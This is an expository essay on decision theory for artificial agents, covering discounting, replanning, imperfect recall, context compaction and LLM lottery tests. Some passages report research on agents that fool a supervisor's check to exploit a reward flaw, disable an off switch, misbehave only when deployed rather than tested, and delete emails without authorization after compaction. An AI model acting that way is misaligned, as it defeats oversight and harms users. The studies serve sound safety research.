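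With small changes to the growing prize, the short-sighted agent does as well as one that looks further ahead. If there is a deadline at step 100, it waits until then and collects 100, the most any agent could get. If there is instead a discount factor of 0.85, it collects at step 6, because a prize of 7 one step later is worth only 5.95. An agent that looked any distance ahead would do the same. Lattimore and Hutter note that game programs often search to a fixed depth, yet serious inconsistency seems rare in them. They presume that few games reward postponement this way.

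An agent that correctly predicted its later choices would not delay forever. At step 1, it should wait if it will collect at step 2. Otherwise it should collect immediately, because its window contains no other reward. Consistent forecasts therefore alternate between collecting and waiting, with the agent collecting at either every odd step or every even step. Game theorists call such a set of choices a subgame-perfect equilibrium, treating the agent at each step as a separate player. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one exists under broad conditions, but this example has two, with rewards of 1 and 2, and correct foresight alone doesn't determine which one the agent follows. Lattimore and Hutter consider this a further reason to avoid inconsistent objectives. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) develops a method for computing equilibria under many kinds of inconsistency,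 using a term in the objective that favours random actions.

### Discounting and the later self

A sliding window is an extreme form of discounting that gives full weight to rewards inside the window and none to the rest. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when the weights it gives to future dates stay in the same proportions as time passes. A fixed lifetime meets this condition, because a given step, such as step 50, counts either fully or not at all, no matter when the agent considers it. If the weight depends only on the delay, the condition is met only by exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same factor for each step of delay. Small deviations from consistent weights, such as rounding errors or a cut-off at a large enough depth, can reduce the agent's reward only slightly.

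Psychologists often model people with hyperbolic discounting instead, where a reward after a delay of d days has a weight such as 1/(1 + d). An agent with this rule prefers 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, which it values at only 55. But it prefers 110 dollars in 31 days (valued at 3.44) to 100 in 30 days (3.23). After 30 days have passed, it switches to preferring the 100 dollars. The agent can satisfy independence on each day and still abandon its plans, because its ranking of the same dated rewards shifts. Independence therefore prevents inconsistency only if the agent's preferences stay the same over time.

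*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) implements both a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter. The two programs differ in one function argument, the delay used to predict the agent's later choices. When predicting its choice three steps from now, the naive agent keeps counting delays from the present, while the sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero, as it will when it makes that choice.

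In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. When she gets close to the shop, she finds the doughnuts too tempting and stops. Beth has similar preferences but predicts that she would stop, so she takes a longer route. If there were no other route, she would go straight to a nearer doughnut shop, unless she liked the café enough to walk past the doughnuts, which she would correctly predict. The program is meant to infer what people value from what they do. Given three episodes, in two of which an agent ate doughnuts, it still assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café.

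Lattimore and Hutter give an example where the benefit is easy to calculate. An agent can take a reward now that it values at 8, or continue and choose between two later actions. By its present weights, the first action leads to a total worth 9 and the second to a total worth 5, but by the weights it will have at the next step, the second is better. A naive agent continues, expecting 9, and gets 5, while a sophisticated agent takes the 8 because it predicts that it would later choose the second action.

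A naive agent can acquire foresight by observing its own behaviour. Suppose a job costs 10 whenever the agent does it, each step of delay adds a fee of 1, and the agent multiplies all later costs by 0.8. Doing the job now costs 10, but doing it next step seems to cost 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, so a naive agent keeps putting it off. If it starts at step 0 and the last chance is at step 11, it pays 21. If it instead notices what it would do, works out its best action at each step given that behaviour, and repeats the process, it reaches the sophisticated strategy after six rounds. It then does the job at step 2 for a total of 12. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) proves that this procedure always ends at the sophisticated strategy in problems of this kind.

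### Agents with no interest in later rewards

Agents with a discount factor of zero count only the immediate reward. Contextual bandits, which many websites use to choose articles or advertisements, work in much the same way. The program receives a description of the visitor, picks an item and records whether the visitor clicked. Its designers assume that the choice does not affect who arrives next.

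The foresight premise does not apply to these agents, because they make their choices without predicting later ones. With the growing prize, a myopic agent takes 1 immediately, which is more than the agent with the two-step window ever gets. In the example tree, it refuses the lock because the fee is an immediate loss and the benefit comes later. More generally, no trader can charge it for a benefit that arrives at a later step.

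However, a trader can easily buy the agent's whole holding in the example tree for 1 before the chance event. The sale is a gain by the agent's own objective, so the agent is not acting against its own interests. A designer who cares about later rewards has given it the wrong objective.

### Tree search with a learned value function

Chess programs cannot search to the end of the game, so they need an estimate of how it will go after the last position they examine. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learns that estimate. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and the expected result of the game, called the value. The program then simulates many continuations, favouring moves with a high probability, a high value and few visits so far.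 It plays a move that the search visited often, and searches again on its next turn.

The agent still replans, but it now optimizes the same quantity, the final result, in every search, so the endpoint it plans for no longer moves. This works only if the objective is stable. In the growing-prize problem without a deadline or discount, adding a value function doesn't change the agent's choice, because waiting one step and then collecting beats collecting now, whatever the estimate for later steps.

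The estimate depends on an assumption about how the agent will play later. Silver and colleagues train the network on games that AlphaZero plays against itself, using search to choose moves for both sides, and adjust the value towards the actual result. The value therefore predicts the result if the agent keeps searching on later moves, which it will. Training resembles the self-observation in the last example because the agent plays, learns how its play turns out, and uses that to plan. Progress can be slow, since *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that each game gives many examples of search but only one independent result.

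MuZero does the same without being given the rules. Its network, described in Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, also learns to predict rewards and how its internal state changes after each action. For Atari games, its value target is the sum of the next few rewards plus the value from a later search, so this target also comes from an agent that searches.

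The later self in a match differs somewhat from the one in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero at Go with about 0.1 seconds of search per move and tested it with up to 10 seconds, so its values described a weaker player than the one in the match. Those values also described play against another copy of MuZero. In Atari, the difference between selves is small, since extra search helped only slightly and the agent did well even with a single simulation. AlphaZero and MuZero both maximize an expected result, so they have no preference reversal to foresee.

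Robot controllers can have a wider gap between the future behavior they plan for and what they actually do. TD-MPC2 plans a few steps ahead and adds a learned estimate of the reward that follows, but it trains that estimate for a simpler network policy, which proposes actions to the planner. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that this policy is much weaker than the planner on hard tasks, so the agent plans as if a less capable agent would take over after those few steps.

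The value can be far too high even for the weaker policy. *TD-M(PC)²* reports overestimates of 15 percent for a simple hopping robot, 231 percent for a trotting dog and 2,159 percent for a running humanoid. The planner helps to preserve these errors. If it finds a better reward nearby, it never visits the overrated state, and the estimate goes uncorrected. An agent starting somewhere else may then enter that state. Adding a penalty that keeps the network policy close to the planner's past behaviour improved results on such tasks.

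Value networks can also underestimate how well a policy will do. *Dream-MPC* (2026) used TD-MPC2's value network to evaluate a much stronger policy on a dog-running task. When TD-MPC2 had been trained without planning, the network's estimates were far too low and were the same for almost every episode. Training with planning made the errors much smaller because the training data included better actions.

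### Q-learning, Sarsa and actions that someone else changes

Q-learning and a related method, Sarsa, make different assumptions about how the agent will act later. Q-learning updates its estimates with the highest Q-value in the next state, while Sarsa uses the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes. If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, their updates are the same. They differ when something interferes and the agent takes an action other than the one it chose.

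Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study what agents learn when supervisors, faults or other interference change their actions. They distinguish "empirical" Sarsa, which learns from the next action executed, from "virtual" Sarsa, which learns from an action drawn from the agent's own policy. They prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values that would hold without interference, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. When empirical Sarsa has a solution to converge to, it accounts for interference at later steps but not at the current one.

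In one experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. A tenth of the time, it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent is in the real task, a supervisor first checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in simulation. If it would, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent loses 3. For each method, all 100 training runs produced the same policy. The averages below follow from the rewards and the penalty.

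| Method | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning predicts 2.8 from choosing reality but gets −2.6, however long it trains. Its prediction is wrong even though its Q-values would be exactly right in a world without the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa predicts the abort and avoids the real task, but if it ends up in that task anyway, it still tries to exploit the flaw.

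Evolution strategies vary whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, so they can find the policy that deceives the supervisor. That policy also violates history-independence. Once the agent is in the simulation, the real task can no longer happen, and exploiting the flaw would yield a reward of 1 instead of 0. The agent completes the task anyway, because a policy that exploited the flaw in simulation would fail the check in the other branch. It acts like a resolute chooser while maximizing ordinary mean reward. Hammond's trees exclude this situation because their payoffs do not depend on what the agent would have done in other branches.

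Poor foresight in an agent can be useful to its supervisor. Langlois and Everitt also tested a small map where the agent could disable its off switch, and another where it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves would be random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite. A designer can get an agent to leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky by treating drunkenness as part of the environment. The program then records the action the agent chose, not the random one that replaced it, and so learns that choices made while drunk turn out badly.

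### What risk-averse networks assume about the next action

Risk-averse agents can differ in the same way. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that learns the whole distribution of returns for each action, so the agent can pick actions by CVaR or a similar measure. The paper discusses the independence axiom and the economist Menahem Yaari's alternative, which mixes payoffs instead of probabilities. CVaR satisfies Yaari's version.

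The training target is the reward plus the discounted return from the next state, where the same risk-averse rule chooses the next action. The network's estimates are therefore based on the choices the agent will actually make later. Unlike the replanner, the agent is a sophisticated chooser, and in the example tree it would pay for the lock if its network were well trained.

Gagne and Dayan say that their "fixed" agent follows this line of work, but they describe it as planning to go left at the second choice and then going right when it gets there. A network trained with Dabney and colleagues' target would never form that plan. It would learn that it goes right at the second choice, and would assign going right at the start a value of 0 instead of 0.7. It would take the same actions as the fixed agent, but its forecast would be correct.

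An agent that correctly foresees its own later choices can still end up with a poor policy. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that this training rule can miss the best policy for the CVaR of the whole episode and also the best one for nested CVaR. In one of their examples, the agent gets 1 and stops with probability 0.5. Otherwise it chooses between a sure 0.01 and an even chance of 1 or nothing. At level 0.4, the gamble's CVaR is 0 when the agent reaches that choice, so it takes the 0.01, and the CVaR of the whole episode is 0.01. Planning to gamble would have raised that to 0.375, because only a quarter of all episodes would then end with nothing.

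*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) lists several later risk-sensitive methods that build on the same approach. Within the accuracy of their networks, these agents violate independence and satisfy all three premises. Lim and Malik's remedy, like Bäuerle and Ott's method, is to choose the next action by its expected shortfall below a running threshold. This makes the agent resolute. Lim and Malik prove that the best policy is stable under the new rule in certain conditions, but it is not known whether training always reaches that policy.

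## Agents with limited memory

The argument for independence assumes that an agent knows which node it has reached and still has the plan it made. Many artificial agents lack one or both. A robot may be unable to tell from its camera which of two similar rooms it is in, and a language model on a long task may have lost the text of its user's instructions.

### Beliefs in place of states

Uncertainty about the present is the easier case. Engineers model it as a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees only an observation that depends on the hidden state. The agent works with a belief state, a probability for each state it might be in. After taking action a and observing o, it updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

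new b(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over the old states s, and the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the gamble in the example tree runs on a machine that the agent can't inspect. A good machine pays 4000 with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.4. The agent initially assigns probability 0.8 to the machine being good, which gives the usual 0.8 chance of winning. It maximizes its expected payoff, and it can watch some trial runs first.

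| Trial runs | Belief that the machine is good | Chance of winning | Mean of the gamble | Choice at the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.80 | 3200 | Gamble |
| Win | 0.9 | 0.85 | 3400 | Gamble |
| Loss | 0.4 | 0.60 | 2400 | Sure 3000 |
| Win, then loss | 0.6 | 0.70 | 2800 | Sure 3000 |
| Loss, then win | 0.6 | 0.70 | 2800 | Sure 3000 |

The trial runs matter only as evidence, so history-independence holds. Two different histories that lead to the same belief lead to the same choice. If a designer treats beliefs as the states, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, and the program can work backwards as before. Replacing the 0 on the other branch with 10,000 changes none of the beliefs. (An agent that optimizes the CVaR of the whole episode would also need its stored threshold, which does breach history-independence.)

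Few programs compute beliefs exactly. A recurrent neural network keeps a fixed-length list of numbers and updates it after each observation. Training adjusts the updates so that the list helps the agent earn reward. The list may approximate a belief, but it may also carry a plan or a trace of a branch that did not happen. Detecting such a trace requires a test that changes the branch that did not happen.

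To update a belief, an agent must also remember the old one. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) that POMDPs and most other standard models in AI assume perfect recall, meaning the agent never forgets anything it once knew. They give several reasons why an artificial agent might lack it. Privacy rules may forbid a driving assistant from storing information about the human driver. Copies of one program may run on many machines that can't share what they observe. A developer may test a program in simulation, and the copy used in the real world won't remember the test.

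### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, showed that forgetting can lead an agent that maximizes expected utility to change its plan. Their example is a man planning his drive home from a bar. His home is at the second exit from the highway, and getting there is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look alike, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

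In game theory, the two intersections form one information set, a group of nodes that the agent can't tell apart, so it must follow the same rule at each. Piccione and Rubinstein call an agent absent-minded if a single path can take it through the same information set twice.

Always continuing gives the driver 1 and always exiting gives him 0. Tossing a coin at the bar to choose between these plans can't give him more than 1 on average, but randomizing separately at each intersection can. If he continues with probability p each time, he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so the trip is worth

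p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now the driver reaches an intersection and reconsiders. Under his plan he comes to the first intersection on every trip and to the second on two trips in three, so he gives probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 to being at the first. If he picks a new p for the rest of the trip, he expects

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3. He therefore wants to abandon his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an intersection.

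Acting on that calculation makes him worse off, because from the first intersection on he would continue with probability 1/3 and average only 1. The new p also changes his belief about where he is. He now assigns probability 0.75 to being at the first intersection and prefers p = 1/2. If he keeps adjusting, p settles at 4/9, the only value he would not want to change. That plan averages about 1.19, still less than 4/3.

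The CVaR agent reversed its plan because it violates independence, but the driver satisfies independence and still reverses. Piccione and Rubinstein cite the standard result that, with perfect recall, an expected-utility maximizer's plan is optimal exactly when the agent would never want to change it. Independence prevents reversals only when the agent has perfect recall, so a forgetful agent's failure to carry out its plan is poor evidence about its attitude to risk.

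### Which choices the driver controls

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the example contains no inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one intersection can determine only what he does there, and must take his behaviour at the other intersection as given, knowing that the same reasoning applies there.

Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first intersection or 4 at the second, which averages 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first, he gets home with probability 1/3 and reaches the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since exiting and continuing are worth the same, he has no reason to depart from his plan, and 2/3 is the only probability that makes them equal. The figure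 of 1.8 came from letting him choose his later action too.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, say it is plausible but not compulsory to assume that a driver's changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They ask why the driver should believe this. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, avoids the question by not allowing a path to pass through the same information set twice, and he models the driver as two separate agents. Piccione and Rubinstein object that these agents have an extra equilibrium, in which one always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which the real driver can't achieve.

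In their own variant, a program computes the driver's p at each intersection, then offers to erase itself and install a replacement that continues with some fixed probability from then on. The driver therefore does control his later action. If that probability is 1/3 and the driver assumes he declined any earlier offer, accepting is worth 1.8 and declining 1.6. But a driver who accepts for this reason accepts at the first intersection, so he averages 1 and his assumption about his earlier choice was wrong.

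The forum post *the absent minded driver* favours a simpler rule, in which the driver remembers or recomputes the plan that was best at the start and follows it at each intersection. This agent never needs the figure of 0.6. The post also notes that suboptimal plans can satisfy the condition proposed by Aumann and colleagues. If the driver can't randomize, no plan satisfies it, because a driver who always continues would gain by exiting and one who always exits would gain by continuing.

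A forgetful agent may also refuse a bet and later accept it without making a mistake. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger in a car that continues with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections he can't tell apart. A ticket costs 30 dollars and pays 100 if the car passes both. At the start, the chance that the car passes both is 1/4, so a ticket loses 5 dollars on average and he refuses it. At an intersection, he puts the chance at 1/3, so he buys. Buying at every intersection gains 5 dollars per trip on average, because he holds two tickets whenever the car passes both.

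Suppose a fair coin leads to one visit to an information set if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. An agent that counts visits gives heads a probability of 1/3, while one that divides each path's probability among its visits gives it 1/2. Philosophers call these positions thirding and halving, and not everyone accepts thirding, the rule that also gives 0.6 for the driver. Piccione and Rubinstein show that a halver will take a bet that wins 1.10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. If the agent gets this offer at every visit, it wins 1.10 half the time and loses 2 half the time, for an average loss of 0.45 per toss.

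A halver can avoid this loss. Tewolde and colleagues pair halving with evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its current choice as evidence that it makes the same choice at every visit it can't distinguish from this one. Accepting then means losing 2 on tails, so the halver refuses. They pair thirding with causal decision theory, in which the choice affects only the current visit, and the thirder also refuses. Under either pairing, the plan that was best at the start is still acceptable to the agent when it carries it out.

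### Finding a plan, and the cost of forgetting

The driver's average payoff is a polynomial in p. Tewolde and colleagues show that the same holds for any single forgetful agent, and that any polynomial in action probabilities can arise this way. With perfect recall, a program can find the best plan in time polynomial in the size of the tree. With imperfect recall, the problem is NP-hard even for trees three moves deep with one information set, though *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) identifies some restricted kinds of forgetting for which it stays easy. Programs can more easily search for plans that are stable in the sense of Aumann and colleagues, meaning that a small change in the probabilities brings no first-order gain.

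A stable plan can be a bad one. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, the agent picks L, C or R at up to two decision points it can't tell apart, and may later pick X or Y. It gets 5 for picking L, R and X in that order, 1 for picking R and then Y, and 0 otherwise.

| Plan | Average | Stable under causal decision theory | Stable under evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C, with X later | 0 | Yes | No |
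| Always R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| L or R with equal odds, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares solution methods on 61 generated problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan finished on only 28 percent of them, while methods that search for stable plans handled trees with millions of nodes. In the main results, these methods found plans as good as the solver's on the smaller problems where it finished, but the researchers also constructed a case where the methods do arbitrarily badly.

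One class of problems represents a developer who tests an agent before deploying it. In a simple version, the agent gets 10 for misbehaving once deployed, 1 for behaving, and 0 if it misbehaves in a test. Suppose the developer runs a test with probability 0.8 and, if the agent passes, a second one with probability 0.8. If the agent can't tell tests from deployment and behaves with probability x each time, it averages

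(0.2 + 0.16x + 0.64x²) × (10 − 9x)

The best plan is to behave about 55 percent of the time, which yields 2.43 on average. Always misbehaving yields only 2, but it is also stable, so a program that searches only for small improvements could stop there. An agent that could recognize deployment would get 10 every time.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures how much forgetting reduces an agent's payoff by dividing the payoff with perfect recall by the payoff without it. For the driver, the ratio is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3. If an agent must choose left for the first half of n rounds and right for the rest, but loses its memory after each round, it succeeds with probability 2 to the power −n, or 1 in 1024 for ten rounds. Chance events can also make memory valuable. An agent that sees one of n equally likely signals and must repeat it twice,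 but forgets it after the first repetition, succeeds with probability 1/n.

Berker and colleagues prove that an agent that acts alone and plans optimally loses nothing by forgetting if there are no chance events and it is never absent-minded. It can decide in advance what to do at each information set, then follow that plan without remembering what it has done. When other people are involved, forgetting can even help. In their example, an investment program that can't tell a free trial from real business has a reason to be honest in both. A customer who knows this will trust it, but would leave if the program could remember that the trial was over.

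### Summaries and lost instructions

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the transcript of a long task exceeds it. Developers can discard the oldest text, but most now use compaction, in which the agent pauses, a language model summarizes the transcript, and the agent continues from the summary. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine and says that many systems compact well before the window is full because models perform worse with long contexts. Some systems compact at fixed intervals, which *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) criticizes because it often interrupts a subgoal and erases information the agent still needs.

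Compaction merges histories into information sets, because an agent must treat two histories alike if they leave it with the same text. An agent that restarts from its original prompt can be absent-minded in the strict sense. If it crashes just after making a payment and its prompt contains no record of the payment, it can't tell whether it has already paid.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) measured how much a summary disrupts a task by taking successful runs of long tasks, compacting the context into a summary partway through, and having twelve models finish the work. The models succeeded 56.7 percent of the time on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 68.5 percent of the time. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent with the full transcript can also fail on a second attempt.

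Instructions about how to do a task are especially fragile. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". After 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the same model summarized the context. The user then told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletion. The researchers ran 100 sessions, using 20 random seeds and five wordings of the request to continue.

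| Condition | Sessions with unauthorized deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the user repeating the instruction | 13 of 100 |

The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 where it didn't. Losing the instruction does not explain all the deletions, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions after the user repeated it. In one session the summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, so the agent may have been following that goal instead.

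Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 instructions into long transcripts of chats, tool use and research, with 50 transcripts of each kind. The summaries kept an average of 17 percent of the instructions. This may exaggerate the problem for chats, because the researchers built each chat transcript by joining about 128 separate conversations, and a summarizer could reasonably assume that an early instruction no longer applied. But each research transcript was a single continuous task, and when gpt-oss-120b summarized transcripts it had produced itself, it kept only 8.4 percent of the instructions.

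Another test used 126 instructions that programmers had written in real software requests. No method kept more than 28.6 percent of them. Keeping only the five latest turns preserved 17.5 percent of these instructions but almost none of the inserted ones, because agents sometimes restated a real instruction while working. Retention was also higher in shorter transcripts, reaching about 90 percent with 10,000 tokens of tool use.

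*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) objects that earlier studies, including this one, did not measure how compaction affects frontier models on realistic long tasks. The inbox figures come from one open-weight model, so they show that an agent can lose a commitment this way but not how often the strongest agents do.

Developers can train an agent to work from its own summaries. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on both the task and the summaries. Compared with the original model, also using compaction, its success rate rose by 6.6 percentage points to 66.4 percent on one set of coding tasks and by 4.9 points to 26.2 percent on another. But *RECAP* (2026) points out that a reward for finishing the task supervises the summaries only indirectly. If breaking a side instruction doesn't lower the reward, this training doesn't reward the summarizer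 for keeping that instruction.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is a separate program that extracts the user's instructions and attaches them to each summary. It kept more than 90 percent of the inserted instructions in all three kinds of transcript. The model then followed the instructions on 93 to 96 percent of multiple-choice questions about what to do next.

### Which premises still have a meaning

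Reduction is well defined for a forgetful agent because it concerns lotteries without decisions. An experimenter only has to make sure the agent still has all the odds when it evaluates a lottery.

Foresight is well defined at the start of a task, but a correct forecast may have to be a probability. The driver at the bar can correctly predict that he will continue two times in three, but at an intersection he can't tell whether his other choice is still to come. An agent that expects compaction must predict how it will act on a summary that hasn't been written yet. In the inbox experiment, a correct forecast would have included a 30 percent chance of deleting emails without permission, even if the agent fully intended to wait when it made the forecast.

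History-independence needs extra assumptions when an agent is forgetful, because the agent may not know which node it has reached. It can average over the possible nodes, but the weights may depend on its own plan, as the driver's weight of 0.6 does. For an absent-minded agent, someone must also specify which choices it controls. Continuing with probability 2/3 satisfies history-independence if the driver controls only his present action, but if he controls the rest of the trip, only a probability of 4/9 satisfies it.

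Forgetting can also make an agent look history-independent. Suppose a resolute CVaR agent plans to take the 3000 in the example tree, but a summary then replaces its context and keeps only the two options at the node. The agent will gamble, as a naive chooser would, and it would do the same if the other branch paid 10,000. It passes the test for history-independence because its context no longer describes that branch, so an experimenter must check that the description is still there before drawing any conclusion.

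Piccione and Rubinstein excluded external memory aids from their model, but a designer can supply one, as Wang and colleagues did. If a file reliably records the plan and the agent's place in the decision tree, all three premises regain their usual meaning. The agent may still rank another option higher when it reads the file. It then faces the same question of resolute choice as an agent with perfect recall, namely whether to follow the plan anyway.

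## Language models choosing between lotteries

A language model learns to predict text, and further training shapes its answers. Engineers don't write down an objective for it as they do for a planner, so experimenters have to infer from its answers whether its choices satisfy independence and reduction. They usually describe two lotteries in a prompt, ask for a one-letter answer, and repeat the question many times because the answers vary at random. Single questions of this kind can't test history-independence or foresight, because testing those requires choices in stages.

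### Tests of independence

Some benchmarks use "independence" to mean the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the ranking of the existing ones. This principle does not concern mixing lotteries. In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models, from the small Llama 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, on economic rationality. Their item on "independence over lotteries" offers a beach trip and a ski trip, each with a stated chance of good conditions, then adds a third trip and asks again. Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested the same principle in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They found that adding an asset strictly worse than another on the menu could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two assets to the other.

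*STEER* tests the independence axiom under the heading of the certainty effect. The model first chooses between $30 for sure and an 80 percent chance of $45, then between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45. These are the same probabilities as in the example tree. The model passes if it picks the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.079, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. When Raman and colleagues asked it to explain its reasoning, its score rose to 0.508.

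*A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* (2023) found that GPT violated independence on the Allais problem, but in the opposite direction from people. The CVaR agent in the example tree reverses in the same direction as GPT.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models more systematically, against all four axioms. To test completeness, they swapped the order of two options and checked whether the model gave the same answer. To test transitivity, they asked about every pair in a set of three. To test continuity, they offered a choice between a sure 20 dollars and a gamble that paid either 30 or 10, raised the chance of getting 30 in steps of 5 percentage points, and checked whether the model switched exactly once. To test independence, they compared a model's choice between two lotteries with its choice after both were mixed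 with the same third lottery. The score is the share of cases in which the preference stays the same.

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered at once, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues, who used only reasoning models to estimate attitudes to risk, conclude that models without a reasoning phase often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

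However, their example of an independence question is too easy to reveal much. One option gives 30 dollars with a 67 percent chance and 10 otherwise, and the other gives 20 dollars with a 67 percent chance and 10 otherwise. The first is at least as good however the draw turns out, so a model only has to prefer more money to less to pass. The CVaR agent would pass too, since at level 0.85 it values the options at 22.2 and 16.1. A question has to offer a choice between a larger prize and a better chance of winning to expose a violation like that agent's.

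The prompt also tells the model that its goal is to maximize its monetary gain. Tak and colleagues added this instruction because the test requires lotteries with a known order, and answers given without a goal can be hard to interpret. Without it, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B, asked to choose between 20 dollars and 30, reasoned that an AI can't receive money and should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the 30 dollars. However, a model that follows the instruction can pass by comparing expected values. In that case, a high score shows that the model applies the instruction consistently, whatever its attitude to risk would be without the instruction.

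Random errors can also look like a systematic violation, even if the model's underlying ranking never changes. Suppose a model ranks lotteries by their mean but makes more mistakes when the means are close. In the example tree, the gamble's mean at the node is 200 higher than the sure 3000, but the mean of a 0.20 chance of 4000 is only 50 higher than that of a 0.25 chance of 3000. Under a standard formula for noisy choice (logistic, with a scale of 100), the model picks the 4000 option 88 percent of the time in the first comparison and 62 percent in the second. If an experimenter pairs one answer from each comparison, the choice switches from the 4000 option to the 3000 option in 33 percent of pairs and the other way in only 7 percent.

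*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) discusses this bias in experiments on people. It cites a count in which 78 percent of 143 studies found evidence consistent with the usual human pattern, and a newer analysis based on valuations that found little support for it. Experimenters can avoid the bias more easily with language models, because they can ask the same question hundreds of times in fresh sessions. The noisy model above picks the 4000 option more than half the time in both comparisons, whereas a true reversal would produce a different majority choice in each.

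### Is a lottery worth the average of its outcomes?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested expected utility without using mixtures. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and presented each pair in both orders. From the answers they estimated a utility for every outcome, modelled as a bell curve with its own mean and spread, so two outcomes with overlapping curves produce mixed answers.

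Mazeika and colleagues then added lotteries to the list. Some stated the odds, such as a 50 percent chance of 100 dollars and otherwise nothing. Others left the model to judge the odds. For example, "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" is implicitly a lottery over the possible candidates. For each lottery, they compared the utility estimated from the model's choices with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. The mean absolute error was smaller for more capable models. For the implicit lotteries, the correlation between this error and scores on a standard knowledge test was −0.676.

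If this error were zero for every lottery, the model would rank lotteries by expected utility and therefore satisfy independence. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, would never reverse its preference between them.

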